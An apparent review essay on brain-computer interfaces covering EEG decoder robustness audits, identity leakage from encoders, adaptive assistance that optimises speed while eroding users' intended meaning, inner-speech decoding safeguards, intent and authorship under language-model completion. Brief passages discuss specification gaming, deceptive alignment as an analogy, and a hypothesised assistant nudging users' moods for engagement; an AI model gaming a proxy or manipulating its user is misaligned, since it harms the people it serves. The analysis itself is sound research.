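Bindra also applied the margin test, the check that bears on the user's safety, and no prediction passed it at any non-zero disturbance, which makes the headline result less surprising. If *L* is a correct upper limit, the first check can't fail for any network, however fragile, so we learn nothing about the decoder from its success with nine people. The audit is better evidence against accepting the wrong certificate than against certification itself.

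The margin test may be too strict. Bindra calculated *L* by multiplying the limits of the individual layers, which usually gives far too high a figure, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*. For example, five layers that can each triple a change give a limit of 243, even if no change to a real input is tripled by every layer. As an alternative, they describe building networks from layers whose limit is 1 and training them for large margins. Whether that would work for EEG is an open question. Even then, Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. EEGNet was wrong about four times in ten on undisturbed signals, and a certificate for one of those predictions would only guarantee that disturbances within the certified range left the wrong answer unchanged.

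Two older decoders lost 33.5 and 24.4 points under the same attack, and Bindra concludes from this that the gap between certificate and performance does not depend on architecture. But neither decoder had a certificate, so the comparison shows only that they are also fragile.

Bindra also simulated some ordinary faults, which matter more to most users than a program searching for the worst case. Strong noise in the high-beta band (a range of fast brain rhythms) lowered EEGNet's score by 31.9 points, and even the mildest loss of channels lowered it by 15.6. Shifting the signal slightly in time lowered it by less than two. Bindra added these faults after preprocessing, so a real device might filter some of them out or make them worse.

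### What the encoder keeps and discards

The second audit used the same nine people and examined how much of the original signal remains in *z*. Bindra trained an encoder only to classify movements, froze it, and then trained a second network to reconstruct the EEG from *z*. Bindra compared this encoder with one trained to classify and reconstruct at the same time.

The added objective reduced the reconstruction's point-by-point error (mean squared error) by 0.113, but it increased the error in the signal's frequency content by 1.75 on a logarithmic scale, and classification accuracy fell from 49.4% to 47.8%. When Bindra added a term for frequency content, the frequency error fell by 2.2 relative to the classifier alone, but the point-by-point improvement disappeared. A likely explanation is that slow waves are the largest part of EEG, so a smooth reconstruction can have a small point-by-point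 error while missing the weaker fast rhythms.

Bindra calls this proxy-fidelity divergence. It shows that "preserves the signal" can mean different things, so a developer who adds a fidelity term has to specify which kind. It is weaker evidence of harm to users, because users of a movement decoder don't need it to reconstruct their EEG, and a good decoder should discard a lot, including blinks. Fidelity to the recording is different from intent fidelity, which is how closely the output matches what the person meant.

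The third audit tested whether an emotion encoder retains people's identities, which it ought to discard. Bindra trained an encoder to recognise four emotions in recordings from 15 people, then trained a simple classifier to name the person from *z*. In a session that neither had seen, the classifier was right 48.1% of the time, against 6.7% for guessing. Three other types of classifier scored between 35% and 43%. When Bindra shuffled the identity labels, all four fell to chance, so the result isn't an artefact of the method. Removing the 12 directions in *z* that best separated the people lowered the first classifier's accuracy to about 30%, with no loss in emotion recognition. Three training runs are too few for a conventional significance test, but the difference from chance is large.

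The loss neither rewarded nor penalised the encoder for keeping information about identity. Such leakage is a privacy risk, and it also conflicts with the aim of the second audit. An encoder that preserves more of the signal will probably preserve more of what identifies the person. Bindra's *W* includes both fidelity and privacy, without indicating how to trade one against the other.

### Neuroadaptive overfitting

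Bindra's decoders stay fixed after training. Nagarajan is concerned with assistance layers that continue to adapt while someone uses them, and proposes the term neuroadaptive overfitting for a particular way they can go wrong. If *a* is the changing assistance, the condition is

$$\Delta P_{\text{proximal}}(a) > 0 \quad \text{while} \quad \Delta G_{\text{durable}}(a) < 0$$

*P* is a short-term measure of performance, such as speed or how quickly the user accepts a suggestion. *G* is a longer-term goal that the user or clinician chose in advance. Δ is the change in *P* or *G* as the assistance adapts.

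In a hypothetical case, a speech system completes sentences and counts every quick acceptance as a success. In the first week, its user produces 40 words a minute (*P*) and, when asked later, endorses 90% of the sentences as what they meant (*G*). By the eighth week, *P* has risen to 60 words a minute and *G* has fallen to 75%. The system has learned to offer bland, likely sentences, which the user accepts because correcting them is tiring.

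The same figures could have other causes, and Nagarajan's definition excludes several of them:

- If the electrodes had deteriorated and the phoneme estimates were worse, the cause would be decoder error. Running the same recorded signals through the first-week and eighth-week assistance would help to tell the difference.
- If the system had pushed bland completions equally hard from the first day, that would be over-assistance. Neuroadaptive overfitting requires the assistance, or its effective behaviour, to change with use.
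- If the assistance were sound but the user had stopped reading the suggestions, the problem would be over-reliance.

Over-reliance can cause overfitting, so the two are hard to separate in practice. When a tired user accepts the decoder's output without reading it, the system still learns from that acceptance.

*G* differs in other uses. A rehabilitation robot that completes each movement for the patient improves the score for that session, but the patient may then make too little effort and too few errors to learn. Stimulation that relieves a symptom quickly may work less well over months.

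Nagarajan reports no experiment. The closest evidence comes from an interface that reads muscle activity. In *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024), 14 people tensed their forearms to make a cursor follow a target while the decoder adapted to them. A higher penalty on large decoder weights meant that the same muscle activity moved the cursor less. Tracking improved about as much with a high penalty as with a low one, but participants' estimated effort was greater, which tracking error alone would not have shown.

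This falls short of neuroadaptive overfitting because performance stayed the same instead of rising, and muscle effort during a short task is not a lasting goal. The effort estimate is also open to dispute. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, shows that two different patterns of user behaviour can produce identical estimates, because a changing decoder also changes the situations to which the user responds, so the data reflect both together. Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder to help isolate the user's response. A study of neuroadaptive overfitting would face the same difficulty, since it has to show that the assistance became worse, not only that the person changed.

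The muscle study's researchers regard this kind of influence as useful. Sam Burden, a senior author, told Gillam (2026), in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, that a rehabilitation interface could elicit muscle activity that is hard to produce on instruction, in which case the extra effort would be the goal. Whether a shift in the user's behaviour counts as misalignment depends on what the user wanted, so *G* has to be fixed before the data are collected.

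### Fast, guarded and slow assistance

Nagarajan's remedy, called Slow-Fast BCI, is a supervisory program that decides how freely the assistance may act:

$$m_t = \pi(E_t, U_t, S_t, F_t, G_t)$$

At each moment *t*, the policy π selects a mode *m*: fast, guarded or slow. The choice depends on the decoder's evidence *E*, the uncertainty *U* (including signs that the signals have changed), the stakes *S*, the user's state *F* (such as fatigue) and the goals *G*.

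Suppose a user tries to say "I can't stand this song". If the evidence for the final T in "can't" is strong, the system stays in fast mode and speaks the completed sentence, because a mistake would do little harm. If the T is doubtful, the system moves to guarded mode and shows "can" and "can't" side by side for the user to choose. Now suppose a nurse holds out some tablets and the user tries to say "I can't swallow these". A mistake could lead to choking, so the system uses slow mode. Even if the T looks fairly clear, it asks for explicit confirmation and stays silent until the user answers.

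Nagarajan doesn't set thresholds, but a simple rule illustrates the trade-off. If *p* is the chance of an error, *C* is the cost of that error and *c* is the cost of asking, then asking is worthwhile when

$$pC > c$$

Suppose a confirmation takes three seconds. If the remark about the song has a 10% chance of error and a repair takes ten seconds, the expected loss from not asking is one second, so the system shouldn't ask. For the tablets, if the user would give up an hour to avoid the mistake, even a 1% chance of error means an expected loss of 36 seconds. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* notes that a confirmation can also interrupt a conversation, so asking can be a greater burden than the delay alone suggests.

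The rule depends on a trustworthy *p*, and a language model can make a sentence look certain when the neural evidence is weak. The stakes are also hard to judge, because the system has to infer them partly from text it may have decoded wrongly. Nagarajan lists fatigue as a reason to help more but also as a trigger for safer modes. And a supervisory program that learns from users' reactions may stop asking for confirmations because people dislike them, which would be neuroadaptive overfitting again.

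None of this makes slow mode better in general. Nagarajan accepts that some users will prefer speed to fine control. T15's system already has one safeguard of this kind, since it speaks only after he selects the voice. A fair trial would compare a stakes-aware system with both that simple safeguard and no safeguard.

### What the word "alignment" adds

Bindra compares the certificate result to deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training or testing because doing so serves some other goal of its own. Bindra also writes that EEG decoders "are not strategic agents", so the comparison is only an analogy. EEGNet passed because an engineer chose a check that every network passes, and a better check would fix that. Specification gaming, where a system satisfies its objective as written but not the purpose behind it, is a closer fit, and the EEG-to-text models are a better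 example of it than anything in the three audits.

There is a good case that device engineers don't need the new vocabulary. They already distinguish verification, checking whether a device meets its specification, from validation, checking whether the specification meets the user's needs. The certificate result is a failure of validation. Medicine also has long experience with surrogate endpoints, measures that can improve while patients do not. Calling a noisy EEG classifier misaligned may also suggest motives it doesn't have and draw attention away from electrodes, labels and test design.

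Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) make the opposite case in *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*. They argue that a system rewarded for speed or engagement could learn to nudge its user's moods or choices, and that the user would have trouble noticing because nobody can observe how a model interprets brain signals. They overstate this difficulty for speech, since T15 reads his decoded words and marks the wrong ones. Their argument is more convincing for a robot copilot that smooths a movement, or for stimulation that acts on the brain directly. So far the nudging is a prediction, with no known case in a BCI user.

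Alignment terminology seems to add little for a fixed decoder like EEGNet, because ordinary validation would find the same faults. It is more useful for an assistant that keeps learning from its user. Device safety checks often test for parts that break or drift out of specification, but an adaptive assistant can do harm while every part works, and can do more harm as it gets better at its objective. A test before approval would not reveal this. It might show up if a frozen copy of the assistant were kept from the first week and, every few months, the user chose between its sentences and the current version's without knowing which was which.

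## Intent: which brain activity counts as an instruction?

Suppose a BCI user has a visitor who won't leave. The words "please go" run through her head as a passing thought. She then plans to ask him to go at five o'clock. At five she attempts to say the words. The attempt is a command if she also wants the device to speak them.

These states don't always occur together. When people mutter, they attempt words that nobody is supposed to hear. Users can also give a command without attempting to speak or move, if they and the engineers have agreed on another signal. *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis* (Brosler, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant with ALS, known as Bravo-6, who controlled an avatar's gestures by imagining them, without trying to move. That system treated imagined movements as instructions, whereas most speech decoders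 are supposed to ignore imagined words.

Electrodes record neither the agreement nor the wish, only activity that tends to accompany such states. That activity has no single location. *Intention Concepts and Brain-Machine Interfacing* (2012) describes intention-related signals in the frontal, parietal and even temporal lobes. Treating a signal as a command is therefore an inference, and it depends on how common commands are as well as on the signal. By Bayes' rule,

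$$\frac{P(\text{command}\mid x)}{P(\text{no command}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid\text{command})}{p(x\mid\text{no command})}\times\frac{P(\text{command})}{P(\text{no command})}$$

Suppose a pattern of brain activity is 50 times as likely during a command as during anything else. In a laboratory task where half of the recorded time windows contain a command, the odds are 50 to 1 that the pattern signals a command. During an evening of reading and thinking, with one command in every 200 windows, the odds for the same pattern fall to about 1 to 4, so a decoder that acted on it every time would be wrong about four times out of five.

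### Inner speech as a weaker version of attempted speech

The most detailed evidence on how thoughts and attempts differ in the brain comes from four BrainGate2 participants with electrodes in the motor cortex. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from T12, T15 and T16, who could still make some sounds, and T17, a man who could move only his eyes. The participants tried to say seven short words aloud, mouthed them, listened to them, read them silently, and said them in three kinds of inner speech, one based on imagined movement and two on imagined sound.

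Researchers define "inner speech" differently. *The current status of foundation models in decoding inner speech* (2026) uses the term only for thinking in pure meanings, not for imagined articulation or silent rehearsal. Kunz and colleagues use it for any silently imagined words.

A simple classifier then predicted the word from the neural activity. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. In three participants, electrodes in the lower part of the speech motor cortex carried information about the words in all seven conditions. For T12, the classifier was right 97.9% of the time when she tried to speak aloud and 72.6% when she imagined the movements. For T16, it was more accurate on words she heard (92.1%) than on words she tried to say (80.0%).

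The recordings suggest that inner speech doesn't move the mouth because it uses the same brain patterns as attempted speech at a strength too low to reach the threshold for movement, rather than separate patterns. Each word's pattern in inner speech correlated strongly with its pattern in attempted speech, but was smaller. One of T17's arrays was an exception.

The inner speech signal was strong enough for a live system. Kunz and colleagues trained decoders on older recordings of attempted speech and up to an hour of inner speech, recorded while participants silently spoke sentences from a screen. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoders got 24% of words wrong for T12, 14% for T15 and 33% for T16. With 125,000 words, the error rate ranged from 26% to 54% across three sessions with T15 and T16, and each session had only 15 to 29 test sentences. Even at a 26% error rate, a ten-word sentence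 would be fully correct only about 5% of the time if errors were independent. The participants still preferred inner speech to attempted speech because it took less effort and looked more neutral to others.

### Counting, remembering and thinking freely

Those participants knew what to say and when. Kunz and colleagues gave T12 a memory task to test whether a decoder could also pick up inner speech that nobody had asked for. She saw three arrows, waited, and then moved a joystick in those directions. Most people would probably remember the arrows as words, such as "up, right, up". A classifier using her brain activity from the two seconds before she moved identified the direction in each position with above-chance accuracy.

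This could have been planning of the hand movement, so the researchers ran two controls. The classifier failed when she had to remember only one arrow, or when she saw the sequence as a drawing of joined lines, which is easier to remember as a picture. When they later told her to remember the arrows either in words or as an image, decoding was better with words. The effect in T16 was weaker and appeared only after the signal to move.

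In a second task, T15 and T16 counted the 10 to 20 shapes of one colour and type in a grid of 100. The researchers decoded the activity with a language model that allowed only number words and treated every order as equally likely. The decoded numbers rose as the count went on, but not in a control made from ordinary inner sentences. But with the normal large-vocabulary language model, the decoder produced an average of only 0.45 number words for T15 and 2.0 for T16, so it missed most of the count.

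Finally, Kunz and colleagues asked participants to think about things such as a favourite film quote or the words of a song. The decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers chose not to publish it, partly for privacy and partly because they couldn't tell whether it represented the participants' thoughts, since no transcript of a free thought exists to check it against. As of this study, a decoder could detect that someone was counting but could not produce intelligible sentences from free thinking.

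### The motor-intent dimension

If inner speech is just weaker attempted speech, a decoder might confuse a strongly imagined word with a weak attempt to speak. Kunz and colleagues found a second difference between the two that makes this less likely. They had first recorded each kind of speech in a separate block of trials, so slow changes in the signal could have hidden a real difference or produced a false one. They repeated the experiment with attempted and inner speech mixed at random.

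Each array has 64 electrodes with two features per electrode, so the activity during one word is a list of 128 numbers, or a point in a space with 128 dimensions. Averaging over trials gives seven points for the attempted words and seven for the imagined ones. The imagined set looks like a smaller copy of the attempted set, moved to another part of the space. The direction of that move is the motor-intent dimension. If *c* is the centre of each set, then

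$$v = \frac{c_{\text{attempted}} - c_{\text{inner}}}{\lVert c_{\text{attempted}} - c_{\text{inner}} \rVert}$$

In a two-dimensional example, attempted words A and B are at (4, 6) and (−4, 6), and their imagined versions are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The centre of the attempted words is (0, 6) and the centre of the imagined ones is (0, 0), so *v* points straight up. The horizontal position identifies the word, and the height indicates whether the person tried to say it. A new point at (2, 5) would probably be an attempt at A.

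To test how much this direction matters, the researchers removed it from every recording *x*:

$$x_{\text{res}} = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

In the example, this sets all heights to zero and leaves 4, −4, 2 and −2. The words remain distinct, but the attempted and imagined versions of each word now differ only in the size of the number. The results with real data were similar. Classifiers still identified the words about as well, but more often confused attempting a word with imagining it.

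In three participants, the shift was as large as the typical distance between two words, and in T15 it was larger. It also appeared in T17, who looks the same from outside whether attempting words or only thinking them, so feeling the mouth move probably doesn't cause it.

The name "motor intent" is somewhat stronger than the measurement justifies. The vector *v* is the average difference between two instructed conditions, so anything that reliably differs between trying and imagining, such as effort, could contribute to it. The dimension also separates attempts from thoughts, so a muttered remark should fall on the attempted side even though it isn't a command. For a BCI that runs on inner speech, the dimension can't identify commands at all, because the commands and the private thoughts are both imagined.

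### Silence labels and an imagined password

Kunz and colleagues tested a different safeguard for each kind of device. For decoders of attempted speech, they trained a network on attempted sentences labelled with their phonemes and on inner sentences labelled as silence. On recorded data, this network decoded attempted speech about as well as one trained in the usual way. It also gave far less output during inner speech, when anything other than silence counted as a failure.

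Nobody has yet shown that the network works in live use. The inner speech in its training data was produced on instruction, and may differ from a thought that arises unprompted. The network could also silence someone who was trying to talk, if fatigue or advancing disease weakened their attempts enough to resemble inner speech.

For decoders of inner speech, the safeguard is a password. Participant T12 silently spoke sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, and before some of them she imagined saying "chittychittybangbang". The program suppressed all output unless it detected the password. It behaved correctly in 79 of 80 trials (98.75%).

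Forty of those sentences had no keyword. Even if the single error was not among them, zero errors in 40 sentences is compatible with a false unlocking rate of up to 7%, by the formula used earlier for surgical complications. If the true rate were 1% and a person silently formed 300 sentences in an hour, the device would output about three of them by mistake. The language model was also configured on the assumption that the keyword precedes half of all sentences. That was true in the test but would not be in daily life, where most inner speech is not a command.

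A keyword can also come to mind by accident. The researchers chose a phrase that people rarely say, but it is the title of a film song, and songs get stuck in people's heads. The system also has to keep decoding inner speech to detect the keyword, so the keyword controls what the device outputs, not what the computer processes. In *Promises but Also Perils*, Lavazza (2026) argues that users should control both when decoding begins and what information leaves the device. He cites this keyword as an example of privacy built into the design but accepts that it doesn't solve every problem.

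### False activation during reading, listening and gestures

Other everyday activities can also trigger a speech decoder. *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex* (Silva, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on two people who had lost their speech after strokes and had electrodes on the surface of the brain. The participants read articles or listened to podcasts, and in some sessions also tried to say words from a list of ten.

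A detector trained only on speech attempts and silence activated falsely as often as every 27 seconds in one participant and every 180 seconds in the other. The researchers then also trained it on examples of reading or listening, and added a second network that examined about four seconds of activity around each detected attempt. With both changes, the system had no false activations in 63.2 minutes of reading and listening, or in six minutes when one participant recalled memories, such as his happiest from childhood. It still detected more than 95% of real attempts, and its one mistake in the main test came from a laugh.

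These are good results, but short tests leave room for error. If false activations occur independently at a steady rate λ, the chance of seeing none in time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). Setting that to 5%, as before, gives

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{t} \approx \frac{3}{t}$$

The 63.2 minutes are therefore compatible with one false activation every 21 minutes, and the six minutes of memories are compatible with one every two minutes. At the first rate, someone like T15, who uses his system for 9.5 hours a day, could get 27 unwanted outputs daily.

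Brosler and colleagues met the same problem when they ran a speech decoder and a gesture decoder side by side, because an activity can be a command for one decoder and irrelevant to the other. Both decoders had learned to recognise rest only from recordings in which the participant did nothing. When the participant used one channel, the decoder for the other produced a false output in 30.6% of trials for Bravo-6 and 76.0% for a second participant, Bravo-1r. The researchers then added speech to the gesture decoder's examples of rest, and gestures to the speech decoder's. The median rate of false outputs fell to 0% in both participants.

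That result came from recorded data, but the live system did nearly as well. For Bravo-6, the speech decoder had no false activations and the gesture decoder had a false activation rate of 2.5%. The vocabularies were small, with at most ten phrases and ten gestures.

Training can also make a decoder miss real attempts. When Bravo-1r spoke and gestured at the same time, decoders trained on each activity separately missed 34.9% of the attempts. Adding training examples of both at once reduced this to 4.5%.

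All three studies used a similar remedy, giving the decoder examples of what to ignore. This seems to work well for activities the researchers anticipated, but laughing was not among them.

### Communicative intent as an ethical test

Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, want such distinctions to guide how people judge the research. The same field promises to restore speech and raises fears of surveillance, and they propose asking whether a device decodes signals that carry communicative intent. Their argument has roughly these steps:

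1. The brain turns a thought into speech in stages, from abstract meaning to commands for the tongue, lips, jaw and larynx.
2. The late, articulatory signals in the motor cortex mostly accompany deliberate attempts to speak. Without an attempt they are weak and hard to decode.
3. The early, semantic signals are active in many other situations. A decoder trained on them might also produce "speech" while its user watches a film or thinks privately.
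4. Articulatory signals therefore give some assurance that the user meant to communicate, and semantic signals give no comparable assurance.
5. Whether a device decodes with or without communicative intent should therefore inform how people assess it, including whether they see it mainly as restoration or as possible surveillance.

Results from Kunz and colleagues challenge the second step. They trained decoders only on attempted speech, then tested them on inner speech. In all three participants tested, the output was closer to the correct sentences than expected by chance. A device built only to restore speech can pick up some of what its user is silently saying.

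To estimate chance, the researchers paired each output with the wrong sentence and counted the errors. Beating chance shows that the output has some relation to the inner speech, but not how much the decoder picks up, because a transcript could beat chance and still be mostly wrong. Kunz and colleagues also note that an earlier speech BCI stayed quiet when it should, without special training. So the second step holds as a statement about degree, but not as a guarantee.

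Sankaran and Chiong acknowledge this finding and concede that anatomy alone probably can't separate the two uses. They also reject a ban on semantic decoding, because strokes and some forms of ALS can damage the speech motor cortex, and people with that damage may need a decoder that reads earlier stages. They defend communicative intent as a subject for research and a question to ask about each device.

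The signal alone can't settle which brain activity counts as an instruction. T15's electrodes have supported a decoder of attempted speech, a decoder of inner speech and the counting experiment. Developers can train a network to ignore inner speech by labelling recordings of inner sentences as silence. Labelling the same recordings with their phonemes would train a network to read inner speech. The same recordings can therefore produce a safeguard or an intrusion, depending on the labels, so assessors need to know how a decoder was trained and who can retrain it.

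The questions that Sankaran and Chiong suggest journalists ask include which brain region the signals come from and whether researchers checked if a decoder trained on communicative signals also works on signals without communicative intent. The second question is more informative. Kunz and colleagues ran this check, and any developer with a willing participant could repeat it.

Ienca (2026), in *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, replies that knowing exactly which brain activity counts as an instruction would solve only part of the problem. Communicative intent is relevant to whether a device decodes what someone is thinking at the moment, but not to using stored recordings to infer traits or illness. Those inferences can harm a person even if no sentence is decoded.

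### A command begun and cancelled

Suppose the user with the unwelcome visitor starts to say "please go", notices that the visitor is crying, and stops. She made a real attempt, and for a moment she meant it as a command. Whether the device should speak depends on when it commits to speaking and whether she can still withdraw the command.

An experiment with ten people who could move normally illustrates the timing. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a duel with a computer. Participants won a point by pressing a floor button while a light was green and lost one if they pressed after it turned red. The computer monitored their EEG for the readiness potential, a slow change that begins more than a second before a voluntary movement, and tried to turn the light red before they pressed the button.

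People could usually cancel a movement if the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active. If it came later, they began to move anyway, though they sometimes stopped before pressing the button. In some trials the computer signalled and the person did not move, either because they had cancelled a movement or because the signal was a false alarm. A second EEG marker of movement preparation indicated that at least some of these were real cancellations.

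A device that acted on the readiness potential would therefore carry out movements that the person could still cancel. Blankertz and colleagues conclude that it should not trigger critical actions, because the faster response would take away the user's chance to reconsider. They add that the point of no return varies and may be impossible to locate in a single trial. The user also may not know that she is preparing to act. *Probing for intentions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 24 students were interrupted by a tone at random moments and asked whether they were already preparing to press a key. It concludes that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparation.

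Making the decoder wait until the user feels the intention to move isn't a simple fix. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, studied a paralysed man whose implant drove electrical stimulation of his own forearm, so that he could close his hand by intending to. He watched a clock and reported when he had first intended to move. On average, firing in his motor cortex began at about the time he reported. But on individual trials, the time when the decoder first showed a clear sign of intention did not match his report.

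His reports of when he intended to move depended on whether his hand moved. In some blocks of trials, the researchers switched off the stimulation, so the decoder detected his intention but his hand stayed still. He judged that his intention came about 200 milliseconds earlier in those trials than in trials where his hand moved. This is one person's experience, but it means a user's own account is an uncertain standard for timing a command.

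It is probably better to decide when the device commits by how serious a mistake would be, as Nagarajan proposes. A user can bring back a cursor that starts to move by mistake, so the decoder can respond at once. T15 could abandon "please go" before selecting the voice, with no social consequences unless the visitor was reading the screen. A wheelchair near a staircase should wait for more than the start of an attempt.

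Researchers could also train decoders to recognize cancellations. They could ask participants to begin a sentence and stop at a signal, then label the brain activity after the signal as silence. Neither Kunz and colleagues nor Brosler and colleagues report trying this.

### A rehearsed insult

Suppose the visitor keeps talking, and the user silently rehearses "You are the most boring man I know". She has chosen the words and addressed them to him, but she does not intend him to hear them.

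If her device decodes attempted speech, the motor-intent dimension should help keep the insult private as long as she only imagines it. Mouthing it would count as an attempt. T15 normally talks to his device by silently moving his face, so a mouthed insult would take the same form as his ordinary conversation. If her device decodes inner speech, the rehearsal and a command may be identical except for the keyword.

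The case also shows why communicative intent is hard to define. Sankaran and Chiong admit that their notion is still hazy, and that a person can intend an act under one description but not under another. The user intends to compose a remark to her visitor but not to send it. A decoder that looks for signs of communication in the words or their articulation could find plenty, because only the decision to send them is missing.

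That decision needs a separate signal, such as a keyword, a button or a glance at an icon. The extra step slows every conversation, but it lets the user clearly decline by not giving the signal.

If the insult gets out, even an accurate transcript may misrepresent her. Lavazza points out that people need to be free to have impulses they later reject, and that others could mistake a tentative thought for a settled conviction. It would be worse if a language model filled in a half-decoded insult, because the visitor couldn't tell which words were hers.

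Lavazza argues that a person who can't speak might reasonably prefer an inner-speech decoder because it is faster and less tiring, even if it sometimes reveals too much. But he doesn't think that agreeing to decoding while the device is on means agreeing to continuous recording, long-term storage or the use of the data to train other systems.

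## Authorship: whose words are they when a language model completes them?

A woman who uses a speech BCI is talking about her childhood and tries to say "I was livid in that house". The screen shows "I was living in that house". The sentence is fluent and true, so her listener nods, and she may decide it isn't worth correcting even though it isn't what she tried to say.

Authorship is the relation between a person and an utterance that makes the words that person's own. It is easily confused with accuracy, endorsement and control. An output is accurate if it contains the words the user tried to say. She endorses it if she accepts it as hers, and she has control over it if she could have stopped it. An output can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. "Living" is inaccurate, but the woman endorses it if she lets it stand because it is true. A decoder that leaks inner speech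 may accurately report a thought she wanted to keep private. A user who could have cancelled a sentence but was too tired to read it had control over it without endorsing it.

Some philosophers think authorship depends mainly on whether the user endorses the words. In *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, a review, van Stuijvenberg and colleagues (2024) cite Maslen and Rainey's argument that a predictive model always limits the user's control, so the pressing question is whether she sufficiently endorses the result. Maslen and Rainey call this endorsement ownership. The idea fits how people talk, because speakers often begin a sentence before they have settled on its words, so there may be no exact intended sentence to compare with the output.

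The device's output can itself lead the user to endorse it. The review describes a hypothetical user who reads a completed sentence and thinks, "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!" She may be recognising her own thought or adopting one that the device supplied. Endorsement is therefore better evidence of authorship when the user has read the words and could reject them about as easily as accept them. T15's "mostly correct" ratings don't show whether he endorsed those sentences under these conditions.

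### How a common word beats the intended one

For two candidate words and a neural recording *x*, Bayes' rule combines the neural evidence with the language-model prior:

$$\frac{P(\text{living}\mid x)}{P(\text{livid}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid\text{living})}{p(x\mid\text{livid})}\times\frac{P(\text{living})}{P(\text{livid})}$$

"Livid" and "living" sound alike until the last consonant. Suppose the recording favours "livid", the word she intended, by 3 to 2, while the language-model prior favours "living" by 9 to 1. The odds for "living" are then 2/3 × 9, or 6 to 1, a probability of 6/7. A decoder that sampled words in proportion to their probabilities would print "living" six times out of seven. Most decoders print the most probable candidate, so given this evidence they would print "living" every time.

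The decoder makes this error even when it works as designed. If the prior is right about speakers in general, six of every seven people who produce this signal did mean "living", and the decoder is wrong only for the seventh. Errors of this kind mainly affect people who say unusual things, such as rare names, jokes, dialect or technical terms, which may be the words that most clearly mark a sentence as theirs.

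Engineers can weaken the prior by lowering its weight λ in the scoring rule described earlier, which makes the odds of "living" over "livid" 2/3 × 9^λ. At λ = 0.5, the odds still favor "living" by 2 to 1, and they favor "livid" only when λ falls below about 0.18. A prior that weak would also leave many ordinary decoding errors uncorrected.

The same arithmetic explains why these errors read so well. If the recording favoured the intended word but the decoder printed another, the prior must have favoured the printed word by an even larger factor. The mistake is therefore always more probable under the language model than the sentence the user meant. Listeners also rely on plausibility to notice that they have misheard something, so they have little reason to question it. Khajehnejad and colleagues similarly distinguish a wrong sound, which a listener may be able to repair, from a plausible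 substitution that changes the meaning. The woman's sister might still catch "living", because she knows things about that house that aren't available to the language model.

### Word search, rescoring and suggested replies

Language models can remove many errors without any change in the neural data. Willett and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, report that T12's decoder got 23.8% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. When they decoded the same recordings with improved language modelling, including rescoring by a large language model, the figure fell to 17.4%. The phoneme error rate was 19.7% both times, so the whole gain came from the language modelling.

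Restricting a speaker's vocabulary can make a decoder more accurate while limiting what the speaker can say. When T12 could use only 50 words, the network made slightly more phoneme errors (21.4%) than with a larger vocabulary, but only 9.1% of the words were wrong because the decoder had fewer words to choose from.

Rescoring by a large language model comes after the search. Cinà (2026), in *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring*, used T15's recordings and gave several rescorers the same lists of up to 100 candidate sentences. For each candidate *h*, the system computes

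$$(1-\alpha)\,z[\ell(h)] + \alpha\,z[r(h)]$$

and outputs the sentence with the highest total. Here ℓ is the decoder's own score, which combines the neural evidence with the n-gram model, and *r* is the rescorer's. The function *z* puts the two on a common scale, and α sets how much the rescorer counts.

Without rescoring, 8.09% of words were wrong. OPT-6.7b, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, reduced this to 7.80%, or to 7.20% when Cinà also adjusted the weight of the neural evidence. Jev, a commercial model trained to choose among fixed options, reduced it to 7.46%, or to 6.93% with the weight adjusted. A rescorer can only choose from a list of candidate sentences, and in 11% of cases the list didn't include the intended sentence.

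In Cinà's results, the decoder's first choice was exactly right for 68.0% of sentences and Jev's for 67.9%, although Jev picked a different sentence 28% of the time. Jev must therefore have replaced correct sentences with wrong ones about as often as it did the reverse. It helped only when the system combined its score with the decoder's. Jev was instructed to pick the most fluent sentence, which may not be the one the user meant. Cinà acknowledges this, but found that when the two differed, Jev chose the correct sentence more often than the most fluent one. Jev also runs on another company's servers, so every list of things T15 might have said would leave his home.

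Suggested replies contribute much more of the text. *MindChat* (2025) describes a BCI speller that sends the conversation so far, and the letters the user has typed, to a large language model, which returns five possible words and two complete sentences. If a friend asks the user whether she wants to go out, she might see "Yes, that sounds lovely" before she has typed anything. Choosing one of eight options (five words, two sentences, or typing another letter) conveys at most three bits (log₂ 8), and the rest of the sentence comes from the model and the conversation.

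Sankaran and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, compare the language models in existing speech BCIs to autocorrect and predictive output to autocomplete. Predicted output often can't be checked against what the user tried to say, as autocorrected output can, because she may not have tried to say anything yet. Her authorship then depends only on whether she endorses the words. Khajehnejad and colleagues suggest labelling paraphrased or predicted output as "co-expression". Listeners would then at least know that the wording came partly from the system.

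A larger contribution from the language model isn't always a greater threat to authorship. A user who picks a suggested reply sees the whole sentence before choosing it, but she may not notice when rescoring changes a single word.

### Voice without a text model

Direct voice synthesis does not require the system to choose words. In *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis*, Wairagkar and colleagues (2025) converted the activity at T15's 256 electrodes directly into sound. According to UC Davis' *First-of-its-kind technology helps man with ALS ‘speak’ in real time*, the delay was one-fortieth of a second, similar to the delay people experience when hearing their own voice. T15 could say words new to the system, interject, turn a statement into a question by intonation and sing short melodies.

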